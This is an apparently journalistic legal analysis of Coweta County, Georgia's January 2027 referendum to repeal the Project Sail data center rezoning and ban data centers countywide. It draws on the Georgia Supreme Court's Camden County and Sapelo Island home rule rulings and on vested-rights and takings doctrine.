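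The county sued in superior court on February 24. It asked the court to order Sweatt to abandon the election, bar Sweatt from acting outside the probate court's authority, and declare the referendum unlawful. Judge Stephen Scarlett rejected the lawsuit on March 4. By then almost 2,000 people had voted early, The Current reported. On March 8, voters repealed the resolutions.

The county appealed and asked the Supreme Court to treat the result as void. It relied mainly on the sentence in the Home Rule Paragraph that introduces the amendment procedures, which mentions only "local acts applicable to" a county's governing authority. The county argued that both procedures below it, one for commissioners and one for voters, therefore apply only to those state laws. On that reading, voters could petition to change the structure of their county government but not an ordinary decision such as buying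 land.

All the justices rejected this reading. The procedure for voters covers "such local acts or ordinances, resolutions, or regulations adopted pursuant to subparagraph (a)," and subparagraph (a) gives commissioners their general lawmaking power. The procedure for commissioners mentions only local acts. McMillian explained that the county's interpretation would make the extra words in the voters' procedure redundant, a result courts generally avoid. This argument is persuasive because the county could point to an awkward introduction but had no good explanation for why the drafters included ordinances and resolutions in only one procedure.

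The county also warned of an endless cycle in which commissioners adopted a measure, voters repealed it and commissioners adopted it again. The court thought this unlikely, since elected officials would rarely keep defying their voters and Georgia limits these referendums to one a year. It added that it would have to follow the plain meaning of the constitution even if the county's prediction came true.

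The two requests for orders against Sweatt also failed. A court can order an official to perform a duty, but it cannot use such an order to undo what the official has already done. Because the petition was lawful, Sweatt had acted within the probate court's authority.

**No right to object in probate court.** Two of the petition's signers, James Goodman and Paul Harris, had joined the case to defend the vote. They argued that the county had lost its chance to sue because it never appealed Sweatt's ruling. The court disagreed because the county had never been a party to the probate proceeding. The Home Rule Paragraph does not provide for "a county, or any other party" to file an objection there. Georgia's election law lets people contest the result of a vote on a ballot question only if they were entitled to vote on it.

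This part of the ruling confirmed that Sweatt was right to throw out the objection, but it also preserved the county's right to sue elsewhere. Because the county could not take part in the probate case, it could not forfeit anything by failing to appeal.

The ruling does not apply to cities. In *Kemp v. City of Claxton* (1998), the same court considered nearly identical language in a state law on city home rule and held that voters could petition only to amend a city's charter. The justices acknowledged in 2023 that the two decisions were in tension, but they left *Kemp* in place because it concerned a separate law. If the Project Sail site were inside Newnan's city limits, residents probably could not force this vote.

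Justice Bethel, joined by Chief Justice Boggs, reluctantly agreed with the decision. Bethel accepted the court's reading as the most plausible but doubted that Georgians in the 1960s had meant to let voters challenge "virtually every decision of local governments." There was little evidence from the time that they had, and the General Assembly was then reluctant to hand over power at all. Bethel predicted "a frightful season for local governments," with petitions over zoning, alcohol rules, taxes and budgets, and worried that a sizable minority could wear down the majority with repeated, expensive, low-turnout elections.

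Coweta's election is the kind of case Bethel had in mind, with a zoning dispute, a petition signed by about a tenth of voters and a special election in January. But organizers spent months collecting those signatures, and Hansen described the requirement as a high bar for other communities hoping to do the same. The number of signatures needed offers some protection against the constant referendums Bethel feared, at least in large counties.

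### Sapelo Island and the power to zone

The Camden case was about a land purchase, so it did not settle whether voters could repeal a zoning decision. That question reached the Supreme Court in a case from McIntosh County.

Hogg Hummock, on Sapelo Island, is a small community of Gullah Geechee people, descendants of West Africans whom planters enslaved on the island. In 2023 the McIntosh County commissioners changed the zoning rules there to allow larger houses. Residents said the change would encourage vacation homes and raise their property taxes, according to AJC's *Georgia News* (2025). Barbara Bailey, Christopher Bailey and Stanley Walker filed a petition for a repeal vote on July 9, 2024. The Boston Globe's *Judge approves referendum sought by slave descendants to challenge rezoning* (2024) reported that election officials verified more than 1,800 signatures, enough to pass the 20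 percent threshold for a county of that size. Probate Judge Harold Webster set the vote for October 1.

McIntosh County sued Webster in superior court to stop the election. In its petition, the county accepted that voters could amend or repeal decisions a county made under its general home rule powers, but argued that zoning was different. Georgia's constitution covers zoning in a separate paragraph, and state law sets out procedures for repealing zoning ordinances with no mention of special elections, according to ABC News' *Judge orders a stop to referendum in Georgia slave descendants' zoning battle*.

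The superior court agreed with the county on September 25, six days before the scheduled vote. It reasoned that the separate zoning paragraph would be pointless if the Home Rule Paragraph gave counties the power to zone. It also believed that the power to zone was older than home rule. On this view, commissioners were not using home rule when they changed a zoning ordinance, so the home rule petition could not apply to the change.

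This argument was reasonable and used the same principle that had defeated Camden County, that every part of the constitution should have a purpose. But on September 30, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed the decision, again unanimously. Writing for the court in *Bailey v. McIntosh County*, Ellington (2025) relied mainly on the difference between having a power and having the authority to pass laws about it.

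The zoning paragraph lets a county "adopt plans" and "exercise the power of zoning," but it does not mention ordinances. Counties get the authority to adopt ordinances from the Home Rule Paragraph, which covers measures relating to a county's "property, affairs, and local government." Zoning concerns property, so a county that adopts a zoning ordinance is using both paragraphs, and voters can petition against the ordinance because the county passed it under home rule. The zoning paragraph still has a purpose, since it covers plans and other ways of regulating land, and it limits how far the General Assembly can interfere.

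The history of the constitution supported this reading. Georgia first gave counties both powers directly in 1966 and later changed how they fit together:

| Version | Power to zone | Connection to home rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 amendment | Counties could "enact" zoning ordinances under a separate paragraph | The home rule paragraph left the zoning paragraph unaffected |
| 1976 constitution | Counties had separate authority to enact ordinances on a list of subjects, including zoning | The protection for zoning was gone |
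| 1983 constitution, now in force | Counties can adopt plans and exercise the power of zoning, with no mention of ordinances | No protection for zoning |

Under the 1966 version, McIntosh County would have had a strong case. By 1983, both the protection for zoning and the separate authority to pass zoning ordinances were gone. The history also showed that the superior court was wrong about which power came first. Before 1966, the General Assembly could grant counties zoning power, but the constitution did not grant it to them directly.

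The court also relied on the list of eight matters excluded from home rule. The list includes eminent domain, which has its own paragraph in the constitution, like zoning, but it does not include zoning. If having a separate paragraph were enough to exclude a subject, the drafters would not have needed to list eminent domain.

The county's argument about the state's Zoning Procedures Law, which sets minimum steps that local governments must follow when they zone land, also failed. The court held that the law does not stop counties from using home rule to pass zoning ordinances, because it regulates how they use their power and leaves the content of their decisions to them.

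**A county may sue.** The petitioners argued that the county had no right to challenge the referendum in any court. The justices rejected this, citing a 1909 case in which DeKalb County sued to stop an Atlanta election that would have moved territory between counties. They held that a county has a similar interest in contesting a proceeding that could repeal an ordinance regulating property within its borders. Under this ruling and the Camden ruling, a county cannot object to a petition in probate court but can argue in superior court that the referendum is unlawful.

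After the ruling, Webster rescheduled the vote for January 20, 2026. Voters across McIntosh County could take part. The county's *Sample Ballots* shows that they voted on a single question, whether to repeal the commissioners' change to the zoning rules for the Hogg Hummock district.

*Bailey* removes the most obvious objection to Coweta's January election, that voters cannot decide zoning by referendum. But the Sapelo petition sought only to repeal a change in the rules for one district, while Coweta's would cancel the rezoning of a particular property and add a new ban to the code. The court has not ruled on whether voters can do either.

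### Why Atlas's objection failed

Markham dismissed Atlas's objection of October 23 in a separate order from the one calling the election. The judge cited the Camden ruling, under which nobody has legal standing to object to this type of petition in probate court.

In the Camden decision, the court looked for any law that would let a county or anyone else file an objection and found none. That reasoning applies to a developer as much as to a county, and Markham had little choice but to follow it. Atlas could argue that, unlike Camden County, it is a private company with its own project to lose, but the Camden decision did not depend on how much the objector stood to lose.

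The dismissal did not decide whether Atlas's complaints about the petition were correct, because Markham did not need to consider them. Atlas could still try to raise them in superior court, where Camden and McIntosh counties took their cases, but it would first have to show that it has a right to sue there. *Bailey* established that right only for a county defending its own ordinance, and the justices deliberately did not decide broader questions about standing. The Coweta commissioners fit that ruling more easily than Atlas does.

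The two earlier cases show how much the timing of a lawsuit can matter:

| | Camden | McIntosh | Coweta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition filed | December 14, 2021 | July 9, 2024 | October 16, 2026 |
| Judge called the election | February 8, 2022 | July 23, 2024 | November 23, 2026 |
| First election date | March 8, 2022 | October 1, 2024 | January 12, 2027 |
| Days from filing to that date | 84 | 84 | 88 |
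| Superior court decision before the vote | Vote could proceed | Vote stopped | None by December 6, 2026 |

McIntosh County lost its lawsuit, but the case delayed the election by almost 16 months. A similar delay in Coweta would move the vote into 2028. After *Bailey*, a superior court could not stop the election for the reason the McIntosh judge gave, so anyone trying to block it would need a different argument.

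A delay could also allow work on the land to go ahead, because nothing in the Home Rule Paragraph suspends a county's decision while a petition is pending. In Camden, Goodman and Harris won a temporary order stopping the county from completing the land purchase, but the superior court later refused to keep the purchase on hold. In McIntosh, the judge who stopped the referendum also barred the county from enforcing the new zoning rules during the appeal. The Supreme Court left that order in place, mainly because the court record had no certified copy of the ordinance and the county could not prove its objections without one. Opponents of Project Sail would have to ask for their own order, and neither case guarantees that they would get it.

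## What the ballot question asks and what each result would do

Unless a court stops the election, Coweta voters will find one long sentence on their January ballot, with a choice of yes or no. The Atlanta Focal printed the full wording. A yes would do three things:

1. repeal the commissioners' approval of REZONE 24-019 on April 7, 2026;
2. amend the zoning code to "delete data centers and data center campuses as permitted and conditional uses" in every district;
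3. prohibit data centers, data center campuses, cryptocurrency data centers and cryptocurrency mining operations in every district.

The question identifies the Project Sail rezoning only by this file number, without the project's name, the land's location or size, or the companies' names. Someone who knows the dispute mainly from yard signs may not recognize the number. The notice that the probate judge must publish before the vote could help, because it has to summarize the proposal.

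The second and third parts overlap, because taking data centers off the lists of allowed uses would largely ban them. Without an explicit prohibition, though, an owner could still argue that a data center is a kind of warehouse or office.

The ballot question refers to both permitted and conditional uses, which suggests that the final ordinance still requires a conditional use permit only in Light Industrial districts, as described in the WWALS notes.

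Cryptocurrency mining means running computers around the clock to earn digital currency. It has played little part in the Coweta dispute, and the drafters may have included it to close a possible loophole. The City of Statesboro's *Unified Development Code Amendments* (2026), for example, excludes facilities that mainly mine cryptocurrency from its definition of a data center campus. Under a definition like that, a ban on data centers alone would not cover mining operations.

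### What a yes would change

According to Swope (2026), in the letter *Swope Corrects Coweta Data Center Referendum Misinformation* to The Citizen, the Project Sail land would go back to Rural Conservation. The ballot question does not state this, but it would naturally follow from canceling the April vote. The 17 conditions would also end because they are part of that approval.

WABE's *Palmetto residents unclear on Project Peach* described Rural Conservation land as being for farming and low-density single-family houses. After a yes vote, the owner could still build whatever the old zoning allows or apply for a different rezoning. The question would not stop the commissioners from rezoning the same land for warehouses, which make up most of what Prologis owns. A voter who mainly wants to keep the woods would be protecting them only from data centers.

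After a yes vote, no zoning district elsewhere in the unincorporated county would allow a data center, so no application could succeed until the code was changed. At present, a developer has to meet the county's standards and, in many places, also get a rezoning or a permit.

County officials told 95.5 WSB that a yes vote would remove the data center development provisions from the zoning rules. The ballot wording is narrower: it would take data centers off the lists of allowed uses, but it does not clearly repeal the noise, water and buffer standards that the commissioners adopted in December 2025. Those standards might stay in the code, where they would apply only if a later board lifted the ban.

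A yes vote would also give the residents who sued in May most of what they asked the judge for. They might still continue their lawsuit in case a court later threw out the referendum.

### What a no would leave in place

A no vote would change nothing in county law. The Project Sail land would stay zoned Industrial, with its conditions. The data center ordinance would remain, and the county's current pause on new proposals would last until the commissioners ended it. The residents' lawsuit would continue.

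A "no" vote would not authorize construction either. BTW Media pointed out that a rezoning is not a building permit and that Atlas still needs approvals for power, water and construction.

Swope writes that after a no vote, "any number of data centers can be built" on land that has industrial zoning or later gets it. He is partly right. If the code treats data centers as a permitted use in Industrial districts, an owner there who met the standards would not need another vote by the commissioners once the pause ended. But rural land would still need a rezoning, which the commissioners can refuse, and some industrial land carries conditions that rule out data centers.

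If voters reject the ban, data center opponents would have to collect new signatures and, under the limit of one referendum a year, would probably have to wait until January 2028 to put the same question on the ballot. By then Prologis might have started building, which would strengthen any claim that it has a right to finish.

### How a ban differs from a pause, a refusal or strict conditions

News reports and campaigners sometimes use "ban" for any decision that stops a data center. Coweta has used three other measures in the past two years, and each works differently from the ban on the ballot.

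| Measure | Effect | How it can end | Coweta example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the zoning code | No district allows the use | Commissioners or voters amend the code | The January proposal |
| Moratorium | County stops taking or approving applications for a time | It expires, or commissioners lift it | The 2025 and 2026 pauses |
| Refused rezoning | One property keeps its existing rules | The owner applies again and wins | Project Oak |
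| Strict conditions | The project can go ahead within limits | Commissioners change the conditions | Project Sail's 17 conditions |

Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026), a law firm's quarterly review of the data center industry, calls temporary moratoriums "time-outs" for rewriting land use rules and distinguishes them from outright bans. Commissioners in Bulloch County, in southeast Georgia, treated the two as separate decisions. In February 2026 they adopted a 90-day moratorium to study whether to allow data centers at all. When they later extended it to the end of the year, they also told staff to draft a zoning amendment prohibiting data centers, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Bulloch Commissioners Voice Opposition to Data Centers, Vote to Extend Moratorium* (2026). On December 1 they extended the moratorium by another six months, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch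 commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). A moratorium can therefore outlast its first deadline, as Coweta's did in 2025, but only if officials vote to renew it.

BTW Media reported that Coweta introduced its current pause in May 2026, after developers proposed four more data centers following the approval of Project Sail. The article is not the strongest source, since it repeats the outdated plan for thirteen buildings. But Swope also describes the commissioners as being in a "self-imposed pause" in December, so there is little doubt that the pause exists. Neither source gives an end date. The commissioners could probably lift or extend the pause whenever they chose, so voters can't be sure how long it will last after January 12.

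Swope also says a yes vote would "extend the pause" that the commissioners have already imposed. That description makes the proposal sound milder than it is. A yes vote would cancel Project Sail's zoning, which the pause leaves in place. It would also ban data centers with no end date, while the pause keeps them in the code as an allowed use, so developers can apply again as soon as the pause ends.

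### How the ban would apply to particular sites

The ban would not apply in Newnan or the county's other cities. It also might not keep data centers off land that is now outside city limits, because if a city annexed a site, the city's rules would replace the county's. Developers elsewhere in Georgia have tried to have sites annexed. *Georgia Moratoria*, an online list of the state's data center pauses, lists new annexation requests among the reasons Covington adopted a moratorium in January 2026. Georgia cities can generally annex only land next to their existing boundaries, so annexation is more realistic for an industrial site at the edge of Newnan than for the Project Sail land.

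**Project Peach** is the most difficult case because the commissioners have already approved it. On April 16, 2025, they rezoned the site from Rural Conservation to Light Industrial, with more than 20 conditions. The data center company CyrusOne plans eight buildings there, totaling over two million square feet. The site is less than a mile from downtown Palmetto but outside the city limits, so the ban would apply there.

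The January question would repeal only one rezoning, REZONE 24-019, so Project Peach would keep its Light Industrial zoning. But the ban also covers Light Industrial districts, and the question has no exception for projects that already have approval. Read literally, it would prohibit CyrusOne from building a data center on land that the county rezoned for one.

CyrusOne would almost certainly argue that it has a vested right to finish under the old rules. A court would have to settle that argument, which also matters for Project Sail. The answer would be complicated because, according to WABE, the company's state filing describes construction in phases over about ten years. When a ban took effect, CyrusOne might have spent heavily on some buildings and nothing on others.

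The petition also includes Project Sail but leaves out Project Peach, a difference that is hard to explain by their zoning history. Both projects involved rezoning Rural Conservation land for industrial use, and according to county documents, the comprehensive plan did "not lend support" to the Project Peach rezoning. Organizers may have left Peach out because its approval was already more than a year old, or because their campaign began with Project Sail's neighbors.

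In 2026 the commissioners unanimously rejected Project Oak, a data center proposed for land off Walt Sanders Road, between two industrial areas. The county had zoned the site for industrial use in 2024, but the commissioners limited it to offices and warehouses with no more than 2.1 million square feet. The developer wanted them to allow a data center and a larger development.

Fisher, who had voted for both Peach and Sail, voted against Project Oak. In The Citizen's *Fisher Explains Vote Against Project Oak Data Center*, he said he had heard nearby residents' concerns and "wasn't convinced that we should change the zoning conditions." He added that supporting one data center did not commit him to supporting the next.

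The owner of the Oak site can build offices and warehouses there today, and neither result in January would change that. If voters rejected the ban, the owner could ask the commissioners again once the pause ended. If voters approved it, changing the site's conditions would not be enough to allow a data center, because the ban would apply there as well.

The Oak vote supports the view that a countywide ban goes too far, because it shows that the commissioners can turn down a data center, even one surrounded by industry, without changing the whole code. But they had that power only because the land came with conditions. A developer might not need their approval to build on Industrial land without such conditions.

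Many businesses keep servers for their own use. The ballot question sets no minimum size for a banned facility, so whether the ban would cover those servers depends on how Coweta's code defines a data center. The City of Statesboro's definition excludes data processing that is only an "accessory use," meaning a use that supports the main activity on a property. The city gives a bank's internal server room as an example.

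A server room in a Coweta hospital or factory would probably be allowed on the same principle, even without an explicit exception, because the property's main use is something else. It is less clear whether a company could put up a separate building only for its own servers. The building would support the company's business but would also look a lot like a small data center. The county would have to decide, and an owner who disagreed could go to court.

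Suppose that later in 2027 a developer buys an empty site for a data center in an established industrial park, far from any houses. If voters rejected the ban, the developer could build there once the pause ended, provided the project met the county's standards. In a Light Industrial district, it would also need a conditional use permit. If the ban passed, the county would have to turn the developer away, because the ban applies regardless of location.

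### How long a yes would bind the county

A yes vote would ban data centers with no expiry date, but the commissioners could eventually repeal the ban, and so could voters through another petition. Swope objects to the belief, which he says is common on social media and in parts of the press, that the ban would be permanent.

Under the Home Rule Paragraph, the commissioners cannot change or repeal an amendment that voters adopted by referendum until at least 12 months after the vote. If the rule applies here, the earliest they could undo the ban would be January 12, 2028.

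The 12-month rule may not apply. It is in the part of the paragraph on how commissioners can amend local acts (state laws written for a single county), and under the Camden ruling, that part does not cover ordinary ordinances. On a narrow reading, the waiting period restricts the commissioners only when they change local acts, so they could undo a zoning ban much sooner with an ordinary ordinance. A broader reading would give a year's protection to anything voters adopt. The broader reading seems more sensible, because a petition would achieve little if the commissioners could reverse the result at their next meeting, though the narrow reading has support in the text.

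Even under the broader reading, the rule may not fully protect the repeal of the Project Sail rezoning. It covers an "amendment" that voters adopt, a term that fits the ban better than the repeal. The commissioners might therefore be able to rezone the land to Industrial again within the year. This could open the land to other industry, though the data center campus would remain blocked while the ban was in force.

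The board could also try to weaken the ban, rather than repeal it, by narrowing the definition of a data center, for example to buildings that use more than a certain amount of electricity. Opponents would have a good argument that this was effectively a repeal.

Political pressure could keep the ban in place after its legal protection ends. Fisher, Smith and Reidelbach, who make up a majority of the board, would still be in office in January 2028. But their seats are up for election that year, so they would have to decide whether to overrule the voters as the campaign began. They might think the risk worth taking if the yes side had won narrowly on a low turnout, but a large margin would make it much harder.

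Reviving Project Sail would also take more than one vote. The commissioners would have to put data centers back into the code and then rezone the land, with public hearings. The rezoning alone took 15 months the first time. The developer said it remained committed to the project, according to 95.5 WSB, but that was before the judge ordered the election.

### Two decisions with one vote

Neither answer will match what some voters want. Some of the best-known figures in the dispute hold a position between the two. McKenzie, the commission chairman, who tried to stop the Project Sail rezoning, told colleagues in May 2025 that data centers belong "in our industrial areas" and that he was "not against data centers, in the least," WSB-TV reported.

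*Coweta's Data Center Ballot Needs Two Explanations, Even With One Question* (2026), a letter to the editor in The Citizen, objects to the measure as "two substantial policy choices joined into one yes-or-no question" and calls for a plain explanation of both. Voters could hold four possible positions on the two choices, but the ballot lets them express only two.

| View on Project Sail | View on data centers elsewhere in the county | Matching vote |
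|---|---|---|
| Cancel the rezoning | Ban them | Yes |
| Cancel the rezoning | Allow them on industrial land | None |
| Keep the rezoning | Allow them on industrial land | No |
| Keep the rezoning | Ban them | None |

The last position may be rarer, but a resident could want the tax revenue from one large campus and still think one is enough.

Swope held the second position for much of 2026. He had helped found companies that relied on large data centers to set prices for airlines and hotels. In March, he said in The Citizen's *Coweta Residents Mobilize Against Proposed Project Sail Data Center* (2026), "We're not opposed to AI and we're not opposed to data centers." When he and other residents sued in May, he promised that Citizens for Rural Coweta "will support data centers proposed in industrial areas," according to The Citizen. The petition filed five months later would prohibit those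 projects.

It is not clear why the petitioners went further. Several explanations are plausible:

- The four proposals that followed Project Sail may have convinced them that repealing one rezoning would not be enough.
- They may not trust the commissioners to keep data centers out of rural areas. A repeal alone would leave the same three-member majority free to approve another site.
- A single petition needed only one set of about 11,000 valid signatures. Asking the two questions separately would have meant collecting two.

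The last reason explains why the organizers combined the questions, but not why the ban had to cover industrial land. The petition could have limited data centers to land that was already zoned industrial on a certain date. That would have stopped developers from converting rural land while leaving existing industrial areas open, which is what Swope said in May that he wanted. A complete ban is easier to explain to people being asked to sign a petition, and it gives developers fewer exceptions to exploit, but it made the campaign somewhat less consistent.

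Swope's two positions may also be compatible if a yes vote would act as a long pause, as his comparison with the current one suggests. The commissioners could use that time to write better rules and then allow data centers on industrial land again. But the ballot question does not require them to do so, and the three commissioners his group has promised to campaign against would be among those writing the rules.

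Voters who want to cancel Project Sail but keep industrial sites open to data centers have to choose which goal matters more, and they might also consider which result would be easier to correct later. If the ban passes, the commissioners could reopen industrial land to data centers, perhaps in 2028, but developers with good sites might have gone elsewhere by then. If the ban fails, the residents' lawsuit could still void the Project Sail rezoning without banning other data centers, which is the outcome these voters want. But a judge would have to find that the county broke the law, and construction could begin before the case was over.

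## Whether a repeal and a ban would hold up in court

No Georgia court has ruled on a referendum like Coweta's. In the statement Hansen reported in November, the commissioners said they were assessing the referendum's implications and that "legal questions and challenges may arise among the entities involved." They did not say whether the county would sue. Atlas and Prologis did not respond to Hansen's request for comment, and news outlets had reported no lawsuit against the referendum by December 6, 2026.

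The argument that a yes vote would be valid has four premises:

1. Voters can repeal the rezoning of a single property.
2. Voters can also amend the zoning code to add a ban, without the hearings that commissioners have to hold.
3. Atlas and Prologis have no vested right to build the campus.
4. The county can constitutionally return the land to Rural Conservation and exclude data centers from all unincorporated land.

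The Georgia Supreme Court's rulings on Camden County and Sapelo Island support much of this argument, but neither covers all of it.

### Repealing the rezoning of one property

*Bailey*, the Sapelo Island case, established that voters can repeal a zoning ordinance. The Project Sail approval seems to qualify, because a rezoning changes the county's zoning map. The state's Zoning Procedures Law defines a zoning ordinance to include that map, so the commissioners were amending an ordinance when they voted on April 7.

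Atlas could argue that the Sapelo case is different. The Sapelo change set a rule for houses across a whole district, while Coweta's commissioners applied existing standards to one company's application after hearing from both sides. In doing so, the commissioners acted more like a court deciding a case than a legislature passing a law. Courts in some other states have barred referendums on single-property rezonings for this reason.

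The argument is harder to make under Georgia law. *Zoning and Land Use*, a law journal survey, describes a 2022 state law that distinguishes legislative zoning decisions from "quasi-judicial" ones, in which officials apply set standards to requests such as variances (permission to depart from a zoning rule). Georgia treats rezonings as legislative.

The Camden vote also suggests that voters can repeal a very specific decision, since the resolutions repealed there gave the county an option to buy one company's land. But that vote canceled the county's own purchase. A repeal in Coweta would take a permission away from a private applicant.

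In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), an Ohio developer argued that making a rezoning depend on a citywide vote violated due process. The US Supreme Court disagreed, but added that popular support does not make an arbitrary zoning rule valid. Coweta's voters would be revoking a rezoning that the commissioners had already granted, while the Eastlake vote was a step toward getting one, so vested rights matter more in Coweta.

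In June 2026, a Maryland judge blocked a referendum on a data center zone, agreeing with developers that Frederick County's charter does not allow referendums on ordinances (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). That argument would not work in Coweta County because Georgia's Home Rule Paragraph expressly allows such referendums.

A Georgia court would therefore probably uphold the repeal of a single rezoning. The land's zoning after a repeal is less certain. McIntosh County voters repealed the Sapelo house-size rules by about five to one in January 2026, but the vote did not restore the previous zoning, according to The Current GA's *Sapelo civil rights case against McIntosh dismissed* (2026). County commissioners had to start writing a replacement.

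In Coweta, repealing a single change to the zoning map should leave the earlier Rural Conservation zoning in place. If a court disagreed, the land might have no zoning until the commissioners acted, and Atlas could argue that a ban covering every zoning district did not apply there. A judge would probably resist a result so far from what the voters wanted, and the commissioners could prevent the problem by formally restoring the old zoning.

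### Amending the code to add a ban

The Home Rule Paragraph lets voters petition for "amendments to or repeals of" county ordinances. In the Camden decision, McMillian wrote that this language "plainly grants repeal and amendment powers to the electorate." This strongly supports the ban, but the Camden and Sapelo petitions asked only for repeals, so the court did not need to decide anything about amendments. A later court could therefore treat the remark as persuasive rather than binding.

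Opponents could argue that a prohibition is a new law, not an amendment. This argument seems weak, since removing a use from the code's lists of allowed uses is an ordinary way to amend it. The express prohibition goes a little further than removing a use, but if a court struck down only that part, most of the ban would remain in effect.

The paragraph places limits on amendments that it does not place on repeals. An amendment is invalid if it conflicts with the state constitution or if a statewide law already provides for the subject. Under Ellington's opinion in *Bailey*, the Zoning Procedures Law is not such a law, so Atlas would need to find another that conflicts with a ban on data centers.

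The General Assembly could try to pass a law overriding local bans after the vote. But Ellington wrote in a footnote that the constitution's separate grant of zoning power to counties restricts the legislature's control over zoning, except for zoning procedures, so such a law might also be challenged in court.

Atlas could also cite the rule that bars counties from extending their regulation of businesses that the Public Service Commission oversees. But the commission regulates Georgia Power, which sells electricity, while the ban would apply to buildings that use it.

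The petition's wording could cause more trouble. A petition must contain the exact language of the change, which is simple for a repeal, and the Sapelo petition only identified the commissioners' action and the code section. Words added by amendment, however, have to become part of the code. If the Coweta petition proposes to "delete" data centers as permitted and conditional uses without identifying the sections, an opponent could argue that it lacks the exact language. A court might still find the instruction clear enough, because county staff would only have to find the entries and remove them.

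Combining the repeal and the ban in one petition creates another risk. The Home Rule Paragraph does not expressly forbid it. But if a court upheld the repeal and rejected the ban, it would have to decide whether the repeal could stand alone even though nobody had voted on it separately. Some people might have voted yes mainly for the ban.

### The Zoning Procedures Law

The Zoning Procedures Law requires commissioners to hold a public hearing before making a zoning decision and to publish notice of the hearing 15 to 45 days beforehand. The law's stated purpose, in *Ga. Code § 36-66-2*, is to give the public due process when local governments regulate land. The Home Rule Paragraph requires a newspaper notice before a referendum but no hearing. If the Zoning Procedures Law also applied to referendums, a yes vote without a hearing could be invalid.

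There are reasonable arguments that the Zoning Procedures Law does apply to a repeal by referendum. The 2022 law added the repeal of a zoning ordinance to the definition of a zoning decision. In *Bailey*, Ellington wrote that the Zoning Procedures Law does not affect an ordinance's validity "so long as it is enacted in accordance with" the law's minimum procedures. The Home Rule Paragraph also lists petitions among the ways "a county" can change its laws, so a court could see a referendum as the county acting through its voters.

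The arguments against requiring a hearing are stronger. The law covers final legislative action by a local government, and in a petition referendum the commissioners don't make the decision. The constitution also sets a complete timetable for these elections, which doesn't include a hearing. A hearing would do little good because nobody can change the proposal once organizers have filed it.

*Bailey* did not settle whether a referendum needs a hearing. Of the procedural questions in Coweta, this is probably the most open.

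The commissioners could reduce the risk by holding a hearing anyway. To hold one on January 11, they would have to publish the notice by December 27. However, the three commissioners who approved Project Sail have little reason to make a vote to cancel it easier to defend in court.

### Whether the developer has a vested right

A vested right would let Atlas or Prologis finish the campus even if voters changed the rules. In *Barker v. County of Forsyth* (1981), the Georgia Supreme Court held that a landowner can acquire this right by spending a substantial sum in reliance on the existing zoning and on officials' assurances that a building permit will probably be issued. Having a building permit strengthens the claim. Georgia courts have also protected owners who properly applied for a permit before the rules changed.

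Under the *Barker* test, a rezoning alone does not give an owner a vested right, because the owner must also have relied on the zoning. The nearby Town of Tyrone states on its *Microsoft Data Center Project Information* page that rights vest once a local government grants a zoning approval, and that the government cannot revoke the approval afterward. If that were correct, Atlas would have had a vested right since April 7. The town wrote the page to inform its residents, and it has no legal force in Coweta.

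It is unclear what Atlas and Prologis have done in reliance on the April rezoning. News reports do not mention a building permit, a land-clearing permit, or how much the companies have spent since then. Project Sail may not have reached the permit stage. Tyrone rezoned the Microsoft site in March 2024, and that project was still in site plan review more than two and a half years later. Coweta's referendum comes only nine months after the Project Sail rezoning.

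Money spent before April 7 would probably do little to support either company's claim, because neither could rely on an approval it did not yet have. That includes whatever Atlas paid for the land it already owned by late 2024. Prologis might have a better claim if it completed its purchase after April at an industrial price or signed large construction contracts. Neither company has announced such a purchase or contract.

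A court might also consider what the companies knew when they spent the money. By late July, residents had sued and the petition drive was well under way. Opponents would say that anyone who spent heavily after that took a risk. The companies would reply that they were entitled to rely on an approval that no court had overturned.

The residents' lawsuit could also have slowed the permits. In Statesboro, residents sued to challenge a rezoning for a data center, and the city attorney said the suit had frozen action on the project's special permit (Statesboro Herald, *Action on data center special permit frozen by lawsuit, says city attorney*, 2026). Coweta officials have not announced a similar freeze. Without one, Atlas or Prologis could try to strengthen its position by filing a complete permit application before January 12.

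A vested right would exempt Project Sail from the result without invalidating the referendum. The ban would still apply to new projects.

CyrusOne may have a better claim at Project Peach, which the commissioners rezoned almost a year earlier. By the January vote, the company will have had nearly 21 months to get permits and spend money. A court might protect the buildings already under way but not the later phases.

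### Returning the land to Rural Conservation

An owner without a vested right can still argue that a zoning classification is unconstitutional. The Georgia Supreme Court's main test grew out of *Barrett v. Hamby* (1975), which weighed the public benefit of a zoning restriction against the harm to the owner. Courts now begin by presuming that the zoning is valid. According to FindLaw's *Zoning 101*, *DeKalb County v. Dobson* (1997) requires the owner to prove two things by clear and convincing evidence:

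- the classification causes the owner a significant detriment;
- it has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morality or welfare.

Only an owner who proves both can make the government justify its decision.

Atlas would struggle to meet the detriment requirement because it could still build houses on the site, as it originally planned. The site would probably be worth much less without the data center, but Georgia courts generally require more than the loss of a more profitable use.

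Atlas would also struggle to meet the other requirement, proving that rural zoning is unreasonable. The comprehensive plan marks the area as rural, and the county itself zoned the land Rural Conservation until April. Atlas could cite Plant Yates, the power lines and the commissioners' decision that industry suited the site, but those facts only suggest that Industrial zoning is defensible.

If Atlas won, a judge would normally strike down the classification and give the county a chance to choose a constitutional one, rather than order the county to allow the campus. The ban would remain in force unless Atlas defeated it separately.

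Atlas could instead seek compensation for a taking of its property. *Key Issues in Making Zoning and Land Use Decisions* (2015), a guide by the Georgia law firm Jenkins, Bowen and Walker, notes that zoning is subject to the constitutional rule against taking private property without paying for it. Georgia's constitution extends this rule to property that the government damages.

Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land usually requires compensation. The Project Sail land would still have uses, so a court would more likely apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Under that test, the court considers the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

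The loss could be large, but Atlas acquired most of the land under rural zoning, which weakens any claim that it expected to build a data center there. Even a successful claim would be worth far less than $17 billion, because that figure is for a finished campus and compensation would depend on how much value the property lost.

### Excluding data centers from the unincorporated county

The owner of an industrial site elsewhere in Coweta could challenge the ban under the same *Dobson* test. That owner would have a better argument than Atlas that the ban does little for the public, especially if the site was far from homes. The owner could also quote Swope's promise in May to support data centers in industrial areas.

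But the owner would also have to prove a significant detriment, which would be hard because the owner could still build warehouses, factories or offices. The ban could therefore survive even if a judge thought it was broader than necessary.

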